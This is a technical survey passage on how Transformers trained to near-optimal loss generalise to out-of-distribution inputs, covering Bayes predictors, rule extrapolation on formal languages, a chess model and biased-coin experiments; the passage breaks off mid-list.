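# Out-of-distribution generalisation of Transformers trained to near-optimal in-distribution fit

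## What does it mean for a Transformer to fit its training distribution almost perfectly?

Out-of-distribution generalisation is the behaviour of a trained model on inputs unlike its training data. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, are trained largely to predict the next item in a sequence. There are two broad explanations for a Transformer's errors on unfamiliar input. It may predict even familiar input poorly, or it may predict familiar input about as well as possible and still fail elsewhere, because minimising the training loss does not fully determine its behaviour. Researchers study near-optimal models to try to rule out the first explanation and examine the second. To do so, they need precise definitions of near-optimal prediction and unfamiliar input.

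### From a sequence to probabilities

A Transformer takes its input as tokens, which are items from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, word fragments or digits. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the preceding words. A Transformer language model is therefore a function that maps a sequence x of tokens to a list q(y | x) of probabilities, one for every token y in the vocabulary.

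A Transformer first turns each token and its position into a vector. For each position, attention then computes a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones, with larger weights on positions whose "key" vectors better match the current position's "query" vector. Each layer combines several attention operations with a small network that processes each position separately, and the full model is a stack of these layers. Finally, the softmax function turns a list of scores z into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (2022) gives complete pseudocode in about 50 lines.

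Softmax outputs are always positive and sum to one, so a Transformer returns a valid probability distribution for any sequence it can take as input, including sequences that its training data could never have contained.

Training uses the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. If the next token is y, the loss is −log₂ q(y | x) bits, where q(y | x) is the probability the model gave y after the preceding tokens x. The loss is one bit for a token given probability 1/2, two bits for a token given 1/4, and almost zero for a near-certain token. An optimiser changes the model's weights in small steps to reduce the average loss. The training sequences come from a probability distribution called the training distribution, and new samples from it are "in-distribution".

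### The part of the loss that no model can remove

Low loss and good fit are different things, because some of the loss belongs to the data. Take one prefix, and let p(y) be the true probability that y comes next and q(y) the model's probability. The expected loss is Σ p(y) log₂ [1/q(y)]. Writing 1/q as (1/p) × (p/q) splits the logarithm into two sums:

Σ p log₂ (1/q) = Σ p log₂ (1/p) + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

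The first sum on the right is the entropy of p, which measures how unpredictable the next token is and does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model from the truth, which cannot be negative. Since log₂ u is at most (u − 1)/ln 2, the sum Σ p log₂ (q/p) is at most (Σ q − Σ p)/ln 2, which is at most zero, and the divergence is the negative of that sum. It equals zero only when q and p agree on every token.

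Expected loss equals entropy plus expected KL divergence when each prefix is weighted by how often the training distribution produces it. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses this identity to work out what training on unlimited data would determine, and *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?* (Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues, 2026) uses it to remove the entropy from its training objective. Excess loss is the expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any predictor could reach, and near-optimal fit means an excess loss close to zero.

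Suppose a model assigns probabilities (0.6, 0.4) to the outcomes of a fair coin, whose true probabilities are (0.5, 0.5). Its loss is −log₂ 0.6, or about 0.737 bits, half the time and −log₂ 0.4, or about 1.322 bits, the other half, for an average of about 1.029 bits. The coin's entropy is 1 bit, so the excess loss is about 0.029 bits, which is the most that further training could remove.

A model's loss has to be compared with the entropy of the data to show how close the model is to the best possible predictor. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.469 bits, so a model with a loss of 0.6 on that coin is further from the best possible predictor (by 0.131 bits) than the model above, whose loss is 1.029 but whose excess over the entropy is only 0.029. A claim that the excess is close to zero should also specify whether it is measured per token or per sequence, because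 small excesses add up. Over a thousand flips, an excess of 0.029 bits per flip comes to about 29 bits, which means that the true distribution typically gives the whole sequence a probability several hundred million times higher than the model does.

### When the source changes from one sequence to the next

In many experiments, every training sequence comes from a newly drawn source. In a simple case from *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026), each sequence is a run of flips from one coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Training can store in the weights what all sequences share, namely the family of coins and how common each kind is (the prior). The model can infer the bias of the next coin only from the flips in the input, and doing so while the weights stay fixed is a form of in-context learning.

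The best predictor here is the Bayes predictor. It starts from the prior, reweights each candidate source by the probability that source assigns to the tokens so far, and averages the candidates' forecasts with those weights. For the two coins, the forecast of heads before any flip is 0.5. After one head, the weight on the 0.8 coin rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After two heads, the weight is 16/17 and the forecast is about 0.76. Formally, let Q(x) be the prior-weighted average of the sources' probabilities for the sequence x. The forecast for token b after x is Q(xb)/Q(x).

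This minimises expected loss because 0.68 is the true conditional probability under the training distribution, the p of the decomposition, and any other forecast adds a positive KL term. If we generated a huge number of training sequences and kept those that begin with a head, the second flip would also be a head in 68% of them. The argument doesn't assume that neural networks reason in a Bayesian way, only that the Bayes predictor minimises the loss. Feder and Urbanke caution that a network whose loss matches the Bayes predictor's need not be computing a posterior internally.

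The same idea applies to tasks with numerical answers. In *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023) consider prompts that contain example pairs (x, f(x)) for a hidden function f, followed by a new x. Under squared-error loss, the optimal answer is the posterior mean, which is the average of f(x) over all functions in the training family, weighted by how probable each function is given the examples. If training mixes several families, the optimum is a weighted sum of the families' separate answers. Each family's weight is proportional to its share of the training data times the probability density it assigns to the prompt. A model that behaves this way does not recognise the task in one step and solve it in another.

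Studies with hidden sources often report regret instead of excess loss. Regret, as Feder and Urbanke use the word, is the expected extra loss compared with a predictor that is given the sequence's actual parameters. For the two coins, a predictor given the coin's bias loses 0.722 bits per flip. The Bayes predictor loses 1 bit on the first flip and about 0.904 on the second, so its regret is 0.278 and then 0.182, shrinking towards zero as flips accumulate. Its excess loss is zero throughout, because no predictor limited to the visible flips could do better. A Transformer with a regret of 0.200 on the second flip therefore has an excess loss of only about 0.018, and the other 0.182 comes from not having the coin's bias.

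The gap to Bayes, as Feder and Urbanke call it, is the Transformer's regret minus the Bayes predictor's regret. It equals the excess loss when the test sources follow the training prior, but not when the test distribution changes. For example, if every test coin has bias 0.8, a predictor that always outputs 0.8 beats the Bayes predictor, so the gap can be negative. The Bayes predictor is still the one that training favoured, but it no longer limits how well a model can do.

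### Three meanings of "converged"

Papers often describe a model as "trained to convergence", which can mean that the training curve has flattened, that training accuracy is perfect, or that the excess loss on fresh data from the training distribution is near zero. Only the last is near-optimal fit, and neither of the others implies it.

A flat loss curve shows that recent training steps have not helped, but the loss may still drop sharply later. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) train a model to copy the first number in a list and then output the sums, modulo 17, of neighbouring numbers. For a long stretch the loss barely moves, while the model gets the copied number right and most of the sums wrong. Then the loss falls abruptly to its optimum. Stopping training on the plateau would have produced a model that appeared to have converged but had learned only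 the easiest part of the task.

Perfect training accuracy means that the model's most probable token was correct on every training example, however probable that token was. A model that gives each correct answer a probability of 0.51 scores 100% but still has a loss of 0.97 bits per answer. Perfect accuracy may also come from memorisation. On a noisy source it must, because no predictor can guess fair coin flips correctly more than half the time on average, so a model that gets every flip in its training set right has memorised them.

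Measuring the excess loss requires knowing the minimum achievable loss, which is the entropy of the source. Researchers can compute this for a synthetic source, but the exact entropy of natural text is unknown, so they can't determine exactly how much of a language model's remaining loss a better model could remove.

It also matters that the samples are fresh. Akman and colleagues use the term excess loss too, but they subtract the entropy of the labels in the training data set. Suppose the data set is ten flips of a fair coin, six of them heads. A model with output (0.6, 0.4) matches those frequencies exactly, so its excess loss on the data set is zero. Its training loss is 0.971 bits, below the coin's true entropy of 1 bit, but its expected loss on new flips is 1.029 bits. Akman and colleagues account for this difference with a separate sample-size term in their error bound. The difference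 matters little when every training batch is a new sample, as in Gopalani and Hu's experiments, because training loss and test loss are then nearly equal.

In the interpolation regime, the training loss is at its global minimum, which many different settings of the weights can usually reach, and the main question is whether the test loss is also small. In the saturation regime, the in-distribution test loss is also at or near its minimum. The term comes from *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), which defines saturation as the model's output equalling the true conditional probability, so that the loss equals the entropy. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, compare the two regimes and argue that large language models should be studied in the saturation regime. Once test loss no longer distinguishes models, they say, researchers should ask about extrapolation,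 in-context learning and how well a model adapts to further training.

### Inputs outside the training distribution

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it has zero or very small probability under the training distribution, or if it comes from a test distribution that weights inputs differently.

| Kind of OOD input | Training data | Test input |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-probability prompt | Strings of a's followed by equally many b's | A prompt that begins abaa |
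| Rare input made common | Sums, of which one in 10,000 carries across every digit | Only sums that carry across every digit |
| Source outside the training family | Coins that keep one bias for the whole sequence | A coin whose bias changes halfway |
| New task | Example pairs from linear functions | Example pairs from a decision tree |
| Longer sequence | Additions of numbers with up to 10 digits | Additions of 20-digit numbers |

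The abaa prompt, from Reizinger and colleagues, poses a different problem from the coin that changes its bias. With training coins of bias 0.2 and 0.8, every finite run of heads and tails has positive probability, so the Bayes predictor still gives a definite forecast after the change, even though it rests on a false assumption. No training string starts with abaa, so the formula Q(xb)/Q(x) becomes zero divided by zero. The Bayes predictor then gives no forecast, but a Transformer returns probabilities in both cases.

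A prompt can have zero probability under the training distribution even if every part of it is familiar. Tong and colleagues give the example of a speaker of Indian English who writes "revert" to mean "reply". The word may be common in a model's training data, mostly in code, where it means "undo", but never appear there with the task of drafting a reply.

Of the kinds of input in the table, only rare inputs occur in the training distribution, and they contribute very little to the average loss. If a model's excess loss is 5 bits on inputs that make up one ten-thousandth of the data, those inputs add only 0.0005 bits to the average. On a test set made up entirely of such inputs, the average excess loss is 5 bits.

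Whether other prompts have zero probability under the training distribution depends on how the training data were generated. If training had a strict length limit, every longer sequence has zero probability. For a model trained on linear functions, a prompt with examples from a decision tree is improbable but still possible if the training examples contained noise. Without noise, a few examples can be enough to make the prompt impossible. The choice of training tasks also matters. If a model was trained on a thousand fixed linear functions, its prior covers only those functions, so any other linear function is a new task. The Bayes predictor assigns zero posterior probability to any task with zero prior probability, however many examples the prompt contains.

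## How far does a near-minimal loss fix behaviour on other inputs?

A near-minimal loss guarantees good predictions on any kind of prompt that is common enough in training. The guarantee weakens as prompts get rarer and disappears for prompts that never occur in training. On those prompts, models with almost the same loss can behave very differently, although ordinary training does not make their behaviour random.

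### What a small excess loss guarantees

Because KL divergence is never negative, very good predictions on common prompts can't cancel out bad ones on rare prompts. Take a class of prompts that makes up a share m of the training distribution, and let E be the model's total excess loss. The class contributes m times its own average excess to the total, and all other prompts contribute at least zero, so

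average excess loss in the class ≤ E / m

With a total excess of 0.01 bits, a class that makes up 10% of the data has an average excess of at most 0.1 bits. The limit is 1 bit for a class that makes up 1% of the data and 100 bits for one that makes up 0.01%.

These numbers are easiest to interpret when every prompt has a single right answer and the model answers with its most probable token. If that answer is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most 1/2, so the excess loss on that prompt is at least 1 bit. The share of wrong answers in a class is therefore no larger than the class's average excess in bits. The model gets at most one prompt in ten wrong in the 10% class, but it could get every prompt wrong in the 1% class. The bound is useless for the 0.01% class, since even a model that spread its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 15.6 bits.

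The class must consist of prompts, not outcomes. The earlier model, which assigns (0.6, 0.4) to a fair coin, has an excess loss of 0.029 bits. On the half of flips that land tails, its loss exceeds the true distribution's by 0.322 bits, far more than 0.029 / 0.5 ≈ 0.06 bits. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) points out that this difference can have either sign on a single outcome.

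A similar bound applies when the test distribution differs from the training distribution. If no prompt is more than k times as common in testing as in training, the excess loss in testing is at most k times the excess loss in training. Neither bound can be improved from the loss alone, because a model's entire excess loss may fall in the class of interest. There is no bound when m is zero.

### Prompts that training never produces

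Reizinger and colleagues distinguish functional, ε- and parameter non-identifiability. The functional kind arises when some prompts have zero probability under the training distribution. A language model defines a conditional distribution for every prompt, but the loss depends only on the prompts that occur in training. *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models* (Mészáros, Ujváry et al., 2024) gives a minimal example with sequences of two binary symbols, the first of which is always 1 in training. Two models can both predict correctly after a 1 but differ after a 0, with one predicting 0 and the other 1. Their losses are equal on any amount of training data because no training sequence starts with 0.

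Reizinger and colleagues looked for this freedom in Transformers trained on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ. Two rules define these strings: the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and no a follows a b. The training set contained all 128 such strings up to length 256, so it covered the whole training distribution. The researchers tested the models on all 256 possible eight-letter prompts. Only five of these can begin a training string (aaaaaaaa, aaaaaaab and so on to aaaabbbb). Most of the other 251 already have an a after a b, and the rest have more b's than a's. A model cannot complete any of these 251 prompts to a valid string, but it can still make the counts equal, which Reizinger and colleagues call "rule extrapolation".

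Over 20 seeds, the models made the counts equal on an average of 43.7% of the impossible prompts, with individual runs ranging from 33.9% to 62.9%. Reizinger and colleagues compare this with a chance level of zero, which they measured before training. That comparison is too generous because 69 of the 251 prompts already contain four of each letter, so a model that ended every string immediately would score 27.5%. The trained Transformers beat this score too, but by a much smaller margin.

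Reizinger and colleagues also trained models with an additional loss term on impossible prompts. The extra examples had completions that made the counts equal for "oracle" models, and completions that left one letter too many for "adversarial" models. Oracle models extrapolated the counting rule on 83% of the impossible prompts on average, while adversarial models did not extrapolate it on any prompt in any run. The mean validation losses were 0.0199 for the oracle models, 0.0215 for the ordinary ones and 0.0223 for the adversarial ones.

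These losses are close but not identical, so the experiment shows opposite behaviour only at nearly equal loss. It still shows that behaviour can differ this much between actual Transformers of one design, and not only between abstract distributions. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce an adversarial model, since the researchers needed extra data to get one.

### Does the architecture matter?

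Mészáros and colleagues extended the experiment to six formal languages and five architectures, with five seeds each. Besides the Transformer, they trained a linear model and three networks that read a sequence one token at a time and carry a memory forward: the LSTM, its newer variant xLSTM, and Mamba. Two of the languages are regular, meaning a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise them. Two are context-free, such as properly nested brackets, and two are context-sensitive, a class that can require still more memory.

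Each language combines two rules, and each test prompt breaks one of them. In the bracket languages, for example, the test prompts begin with a closing parenthesis, but the model can still pair up the square brackets. The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each architecture followed the other rule. It leaves out the linear model, which could not fit the training data. Chance is the score of a model that gives all tokens equal probability.

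| Language | Rule that can still hold | Transformer | LSTM | xLSTM | Mamba | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular: b, then any string with an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 44.5 | 86.2 | 67.9 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| Regular: b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 6.7 | 100 | 100 | 95.9 | 50.0 |
| Context-free: aⁿbⁿ | Equal counts | 65.7 | 37.6 | 43.8 | 29.6 | 15.4 |
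| Context-free: nested brackets | Square brackets paired and nested | 98.0 | 54.3 | 68.9 | 64.4 | 12.7 |
| Context-sensitive: aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal counts | 18.7 | 6.8 | 11.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| Context-sensitive: paired brackets, nested or not | Square brackets paired | 98.0 | 100 | 76.7 | 68.4 | 12.7 |

The Transformer leads on both context-free languages and on aⁿbⁿcⁿ, and it ties with the LSTM on the last language. It trails on the regular languages, where its outputs also broke the rules on familiar prompts even though its test loss was close to that of the other networks.

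Test loss does not predict these rankings. On nested brackets, the four networks' losses lie between 0.266 and 0.277, but their scores range from 54% to 98%. On aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the Transformer extrapolates best even though its loss is the highest of the four (0.022 against 0.019 on aⁿbⁿ, and 0.024 against 0.017 on aⁿbⁿcⁿ).

The size of the Transformer's lead is less certain. Mészáros and colleagues report the largest rule accuracies alongside the smallest test loss, so the scores are best cases. That, together with using seven Transformer layers instead of five, may explain why the aⁿbⁿ score is 65.7% here and 43.7% in the earlier study. Results also vary widely between seeds, with a standard deviation on aⁿbⁿ of 16 percentage points for the Transformer and 21 for the LSTM. The pattern held when the researchers picked the best of several learning rates and optimisers for each architecture,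 but it depended on how they generated the completions. The scores in the table come from greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. When the researchers instead sampled tokens from the model's probabilities, the LSTM appeared to do best.

### Is there a right way to complete an impossible prompt?

The training data does not require a model to keep following the unbroken rule, although doing so seems sensible. In a small pilot study by Mészáros and colleagues, 14 people saw three examples of aⁿbⁿ and then completed strings that already broke the ordering rule. They made the counts equal in 41.5% of cases and kept the a's before the b's within the part they added in 62.3%.

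Mészáros and colleagues also propose a standard for rational prediction based on Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction in which every computable explanation is a candidate. An explanation whose shortest program has K bits starts with a weight of 2^(−K), so simpler explanations start with more weight.

The original scheme treats all data as one long sequence. Mészáros and colleagues make two changes to handle a separate test prompt. First, the predictor learns from a training set D of independent sequences. Second, an explanation is no longer a distribution over whole sequences but a full list of conditional distributions, including those for prompts that never occur. The prediction is

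P(next token | prompt, D) = Σᵢ w(i | D) × pᵢ(next token | prompt)

where w(i | D) is proportional to 2^(−Kᵢ) × pᵢ(D), the explanation's starting weight times the probability it gives the training data.

The weights depend on the training data but not on the test prompt, so the scheme avoids the zero divided by zero that leaves the ordinary Bayes predictor undefined. The assumption is that someone other than the source altered the prompt, so the source has to continue from the prompt, but the prompt is no evidence about how the source works.

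Suppose two programs both reproduce the aⁿbⁿ training distribution exactly. After the prompt abaa, one predicts a b, to make the counts equal, and the other ends the string. Both programs assign the same probability to any possible training set, so training never changes their relative weight. If the first program is 10 bits shorter, its weight stays 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times that of the second.

Ordinary Solomonoff induction's predictions converge to the truth whatever weights the programs start with, but here those starting weights matter permanently. That is a serious weakness for a standard of rationality, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. The scheme is also uncomputable, and it favours the counting rule only if programs that keep counting are shorter than their rivals. Mészáros and colleagues argue only informally that the scheme supports rule extrapolation.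 As evidence that real networks are similarly biased towards simplicity, they plot results from a single seed, in which a Transformer first learned to put a's before b's and only later to match the counts.

### Prompts that are possible but very rare

Impossible prompts may be peculiar to formal languages. Text from the internet contains typing errors, code and random strings, so perhaps no sequence has a probability of exactly zero. Functional non-identifiability would then disappear, because, as Reizinger and colleagues agree, only one list of conditional distributions reaches the minimum loss when every finite sequence has positive probability. The sequences must have positive probability under the training distribution, not just under the model, where softmax makes every probability positive.

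They reply that uniqueness holds only at the exact minimum, which no trained model reaches. They call a property ε-non-identifiable if some distribution p has it and another distribution q lacks it, even though the KL divergence of q from p is at most ε. This definition is broad enough to include trivial cases. For example, a coin that lands heads 50.1% of the time and one that lands heads 49.9% of the time differ in which side is more likely, but the divergence is only about 0.00001 bits and nobody would care about the difference. The definition matters when a tiny divergence allows a large change in behaviour on rare prompts.

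Proposition 3.1 of Reizinger and colleagues gives such a case for in-context learning, in a setting from earlier work by Xie and colleagues. Each training document comes from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states that emit tokens. Each document also has a hidden "concept", such as the link between people and their nationalities, which determines how likely each move is. A prompt consists of n example pairs, each followed by a delimiter token, and then a new input. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the training distribution p is itself an in-context learner, meaning that its most probable answer is the right one once n is large enough.

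According to the proposition, for every ε > 0 there is an n₁ such that, for every n ≥ n₁, some distribution qₙ is within ε of p in KL divergence but gives the highest probability to a wrong answer after a prompt with n examples. The proof constructs such a qₙ.

1. Start with a copy of p. Change nothing except the probabilities of the final answer, and only in sequences that have exactly the format of a prompt with n examples.
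2. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of the two most probable answers. Replace a₁ with (a₁ + a₂)/2 − δ/2 and a₂ with (a₁ + a₂)/2 + δ/2, for a small δ. Their sum stays the same, but the order reverses. With δ = 0.02, for example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2 become 0.44 and 0.46.
3. Compare the losses. All the unchanged probabilities cancel, so only the final answer matters. The probability of the right answer falls by a factor of about two at most, which costs about 1 bit at most. In the example, the average cost is 0.23 bits.
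4. Multiply this cost by the probability that a training document has the prompt format. That requires a delimiter in each of n fixed places. If the chance of a delimiter in any one place is below some c < 1, the probability of the format is at most cⁿ. With c = 0.5 and n = 20, it is less than one in a million.

The total divergence is therefore at most about cⁿ bits, which falls below any chosen ε as n grows. This is the same arithmetic as in the bound E/m. The format's share m of the training data shrinks exponentially, so the model can give the wrong answer every time while barely raising the average loss.

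The proposition provides a different qₙ for each n, but a single q could make the same change for every n from n₁ upwards. This would add at most about cⁿ¹/(1 − c) bits to the loss in total, which can also be made as small as one likes. A greater restriction is that the proof relies on a continuous range of concepts. The limit c does not apply to the prompt's own concept, and the proof can discard that concept only because a single point in a continuous range has zero prior probability. A finite list of concepts would need a separate argument.

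The proof constructs the distribution qₙ to fail. Reizinger and colleagues do not show that a Transformer could compute qₙ or that training would lead to it. They note that even small Transformers with imperfect loss learn in context, which they attribute to inductive bias.

### When a Transformer has to fail

There is a stronger result about Transformers themselves for one task, copying a string of bits. In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) study this task using a continuity theorem by Pasten and colleagues, which covers decoder-only Transformers with most of the usual position encodings. The theorem shows that such a model gives almost the same output for two inputs that have the same length and last symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of positions.

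Suppose that a model correctly and confidently copies every prefix of an endless bit string α. Take the first N bits, for some large N, and flip one of them to get β. The two inputs differ in only 1/N of their positions, so the model's output barely changes, and it gets the flipped bit wrong by writing α instead of β. The loss on that bit may be large, but numerical safeguards keep it finite, so it adds little to the average over a long string. For example, a loss of 20 bits on one token in a string of 10,000 adds 0.002 bits per token. If the model copies α with complete certainty, its average loss on β approaches zero as N grows, even though the copy is always wrong.

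Veličković and colleagues tested this with a string of zeros as α and the same string with a final 1 as β. They used a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits, and Gemma 3 4B, an open language model from Google. As the strings grew longer, both models remained likely to copy α correctly, but their probability of copying β correctly fell sharply, yet the average losses on the two strings moved closer together. The theorem applies only beyond some length that depends on the model, so a Transformer may still copy every string up to a fixed length perfectly.

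Even a lower loss measured only on the unfamiliar inputs need not mean more correct answers. On a yes-or-no task, a model that is right 90% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 0.6 has a loss of about 0.80 bits. A model that is right only 80% of the time but always gives its answer a probability of 0.8 has a lower loss of about 0.72 bits.

Veličković and colleagues trained a Transformer on strings of up to 16 bits to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones, then compared checkpoints from across the run. On new strings of familiar length, lower loss went with higher scores, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so higher loss went with higher scores, and the checkpoint with the best score had one of the worst losses. This is a single task, and one known to be hard for Transformers at greater lengths, but it shows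 that lower loss on unfamiliar inputs does not always mean better answers.

### Different weights behind the same outputs

Parameter non-identifiability means that different weights can compute the same function. The models then agree on every prompt, including unfamiliar ones, and differ only when someone trains them further. For example, a network with one hidden unit that computes b × max(0, a × x) returns x for every positive x, whether a = 1 and b = 1 or a = 10 and b = 0.1. Suppose each network takes one gradient step to lower its output at x = 1, and the step size times the slope of the loss with respect to the output is 0.01. The first network's output falls from 1 to about 0.98, while the second's falls to 0 because it is far more sensitive to changes in b.

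Reizinger and colleagues connect this with an experiment in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* that embedded a small Transformer in a larger one without changing the function it computed. Training the larger network normally led to a different solution with the same pre-training loss, but the two solutions differed by 10% in accuracy after fine-tuning.

As with in-context learning, a guarantee about internal representations that holds at the exact minimum loss can fail very close to it. Under standard conditions, language models with exactly equal output distributions have representations that match up to a linear transformation. But *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) constructs two models whose output distributions have a small KL divergence and whose representations are highly dissimilar.

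### Undetermined by the loss, but not arbitrary

Non-identifiability means that the loss alone does not determine how a model behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Other features of training may do so, and none of these results shows that trained models behave arbitrarily. In the aⁿbⁿ experiment, 20 ordinary runs all scored between 34% and 63%, although the adversarial models show that a model can score 0% with almost the same loss. Reizinger and colleagues compare inductive bias to a prior over the models with minimal loss, because training reaches some of them much more often than others.

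In a larger example, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) trained a Transformer with 270 million parameters on more than 500 million positions to predict the best move according to Stockfish, a strong chess program. Every position that can arise only after a pawn's promotion, such as one with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour, was first removed, so these positions had zero probability in training. The model's output was not restricted to legal moves.

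The model made only legal moves on 2,000 familiar positions. On puzzles from the excluded positions, 99.6% of its moves were legal, and the four illegal moves in 1,000 all involved a pinned piece, which may not move because it shields its own king. On four further sets of impossible positions, including shuffled starting positions, between 96% and 98% of its moves were legal. The researchers also built extreme boards with up to 15 white knights and four white rooks, where 90.2% of its moves were legal. A model that behaved arbitrarily on impossible boards would have made far fewer legal moves, since a typical position has only about 30.

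Move quality generalised less well. The model agreed with Stockfish's first choice on 56% of ordinary test positions, about 30% of positions with extra pieces or same-coloured bishops, and 2% of the extreme boards. Part of the drop may come from differences in how many good moves a position offers. Given the 56% agreement on ordinary positions, the model was also not shown to be near-optimal overall. Its perfect legality on familiar boards is a weaker condition than an excess loss near zero. Legality may also generalise unusually easily, because the way a knight moves does not depend on how many knights are on the board.

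## Does a near-optimal model go on predicting like a Bayesian when the source changes?

Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two equally common coins, which land heads 1/3 and 2/3 of the time. A Transformer learns to predict these sequences almost as well as the Bayes predictor, then receives a long run of flips from a fair coin. *A Research Question*, an online note by Ferenc Huszár, asks whether the model will go on matching the Bayes predictor, do better than it, or produce nonsense.

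In the experiments that have come closest to testing this so far, small Transformers stay near the Bayes predictor, even when its forecasts are poor. In other experiments they depart from it, which sometimes helps them and sometimes doesn't.

### A fair coin after two biased ones

After k heads in t tosses, the 2/3 coin gives the sequence a probability of (2/3)^k × (1/3)^(t−k), and the 1/3 coin gives it (1/3)^k × (2/3)^(t−k). Since the two coins are equally common, the posterior odds in favour of the 2/3 coin are the ratio of these numbers:

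2^k / 2^(t−k) = 2^(2k−t)

The exponent is the number of heads minus the number of tails, so each head doubles the odds and each tail halves them. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds are 1,024 to 1 and the Bayes predictor's predicted probability of heads is 0.666.

A fair coin often produces a lead of this size. The difference between heads and tails typically grows like √t, so it is around 10 after 100 tosses and around 100 after 10,000. After 100 tosses, there is a 76% chance that the difference is at least 4, which gives odds of at least 16 to 1. The Bayes predictor therefore usually puts nearly all its weight on one of the two wrong coins. It never settles permanently on either, because both are equally far from the truth and the weight shifts whenever the lead switches between heads and tails.

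Once the weight is on one coin, the expected extra loss per toss is

½ log₂ [(1/2)/(1/3)] + ½ log₂ [(1/2)/(2/3)] = ½ log₂ (9/8) ≈ 0.085 bits

The average is lower at first because the forecast is close to 1/2 whenever the numbers of heads and tails are nearly equal. The average is about 0.066 bits after 100 tosses and rises towards 0.085 bits.

A predictor that kept equal weight on the two training coins would forecast 1/2 every time, which is optimal for a fair coin. Bayes' rule moves away from this equal mixture because it assumes that a single coin produced the whole sequence.

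Training does little to decide which of these a model will do. There are about 2^t × √(2/(πt)) sequences with exactly half heads, and either coin gives each of them a probability of (2/9)^(t/2). Their total training probability is therefore about

√(2/(πt)) × 2^(−0.085t)

which is one in 4,500 for 100 tosses and one in 70 million for 256.

A model could copy the Bayes predictor except when between 45% and 55% of the tosses so far are heads, where it forecasts 1/2. After 256 tosses, about one training sequence in 22,000 is in this range, and the altered forecast adds at most 0.082 bits to the expected loss on each. Averaged over all training sequences, the increase on the next toss is less than four millionths of a bit, too little for any realistic experiment to detect. But 88% of fair-coin sequences of that length are in the range, and on those the model's forecast equals the true probability.

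### What a trained Transformer did with a third coin

Feder and Urbanke ran a close variant of this experiment. They trained a two-layer Transformer on 1.28 million sequences from coins with biases 0.2 and 0.8, then tested it on a coin with bias 0.4. The 0.2 coin is closer to 0.4, so this time the Bayes predictor settles on it. The predictor's regret approaches 0.4 log₂ (0.4/0.2) + 0.6 log₂ (0.6/0.8), or 0.151 bits per toss.

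After 256 tosses, the Transformer's average regret was 0.130 bits. A constant forecast of 0.212 would give the same regret, so the model's forecast had moved only slightly from 0.2 towards the true 0.4. The largest difference from the Bayes predictor at any length was 0.039 bits.

The model can hardly have learned to do this from its training data. The chance that a training coin produces 256 tosses as evenly balanced as a typical test sequence is below one in a trillion, so the training data almost certainly contained no such sequence. The architecture and the optimiser must have favoured a rule that carries over from lopsided sequences to more balanced ones. However, the result comes from a single trained model, and Feder and Urbanke did not test a fair coin, which the two training coins fit equally well.

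A second model, trained on coins of every bias from 0 to 1, had a regret of 0.003 bits after 256 tosses of the 0.4 coin, the same as its own Bayes predictor. A small Transformer can therefore track a proportion of 40%, and the first model failed to because of the coins it was trained on.

The Transformer matched the Bayes predictor less closely when the coin changed during the sequence. In one test the bias was 0.2 for 128 tosses and 0.8 after that. The Bayes predictor assumes that the coin never changes, so it needs about 128 tosses from the new coin to cancel the evidence from the old one. A hundred tosses after the change, the Transformer's regret was 0.174 bits lower than the Bayes predictor's. By the end of the sequence, the Transformer's regret was slightly higher, at 0.598 bits against 0.569.

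*Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* (Ujváry, Mészáros, Huszár and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that, in small-scale experiments, Transformers were less prone than Bayesian inference to collapse onto one component of the training mixture. The paper compares this with tempered Bayesian inference, which raises the likelihood to a power α below 1 and so gives each observation less influence. With the 1/3 and 2/3 coins, the odds in favour of the 2/3 coin after k heads in t tosses become 2^(α(2k−t)). If α is 0.1, then 55 heads in 100 tosses give odds of 2 to 1 instead of 1,024 to 1, and the predicted probability of heads is 0.556 instead of 0.666. Tempering can reduce the loss when none of the training sources is correct.

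### Sources with more structure

A coin has only one unknown parameter, so a model could match the Bayes predictor on coins by luck or with a crude rule. Feder and Urbanke built synthetic sources with up to 64 tokens for a richer comparison, because the true posterior is unknown for natural language, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) points out.

Apart from the coins, these sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current one. The list of next-token probabilities for one current token is a "row". A setting called depth controls how uneven the rows are. At depth 0 the random factors that shape a row are absent, and at greater depths a few next tokens dominate. The sources belong to several families:

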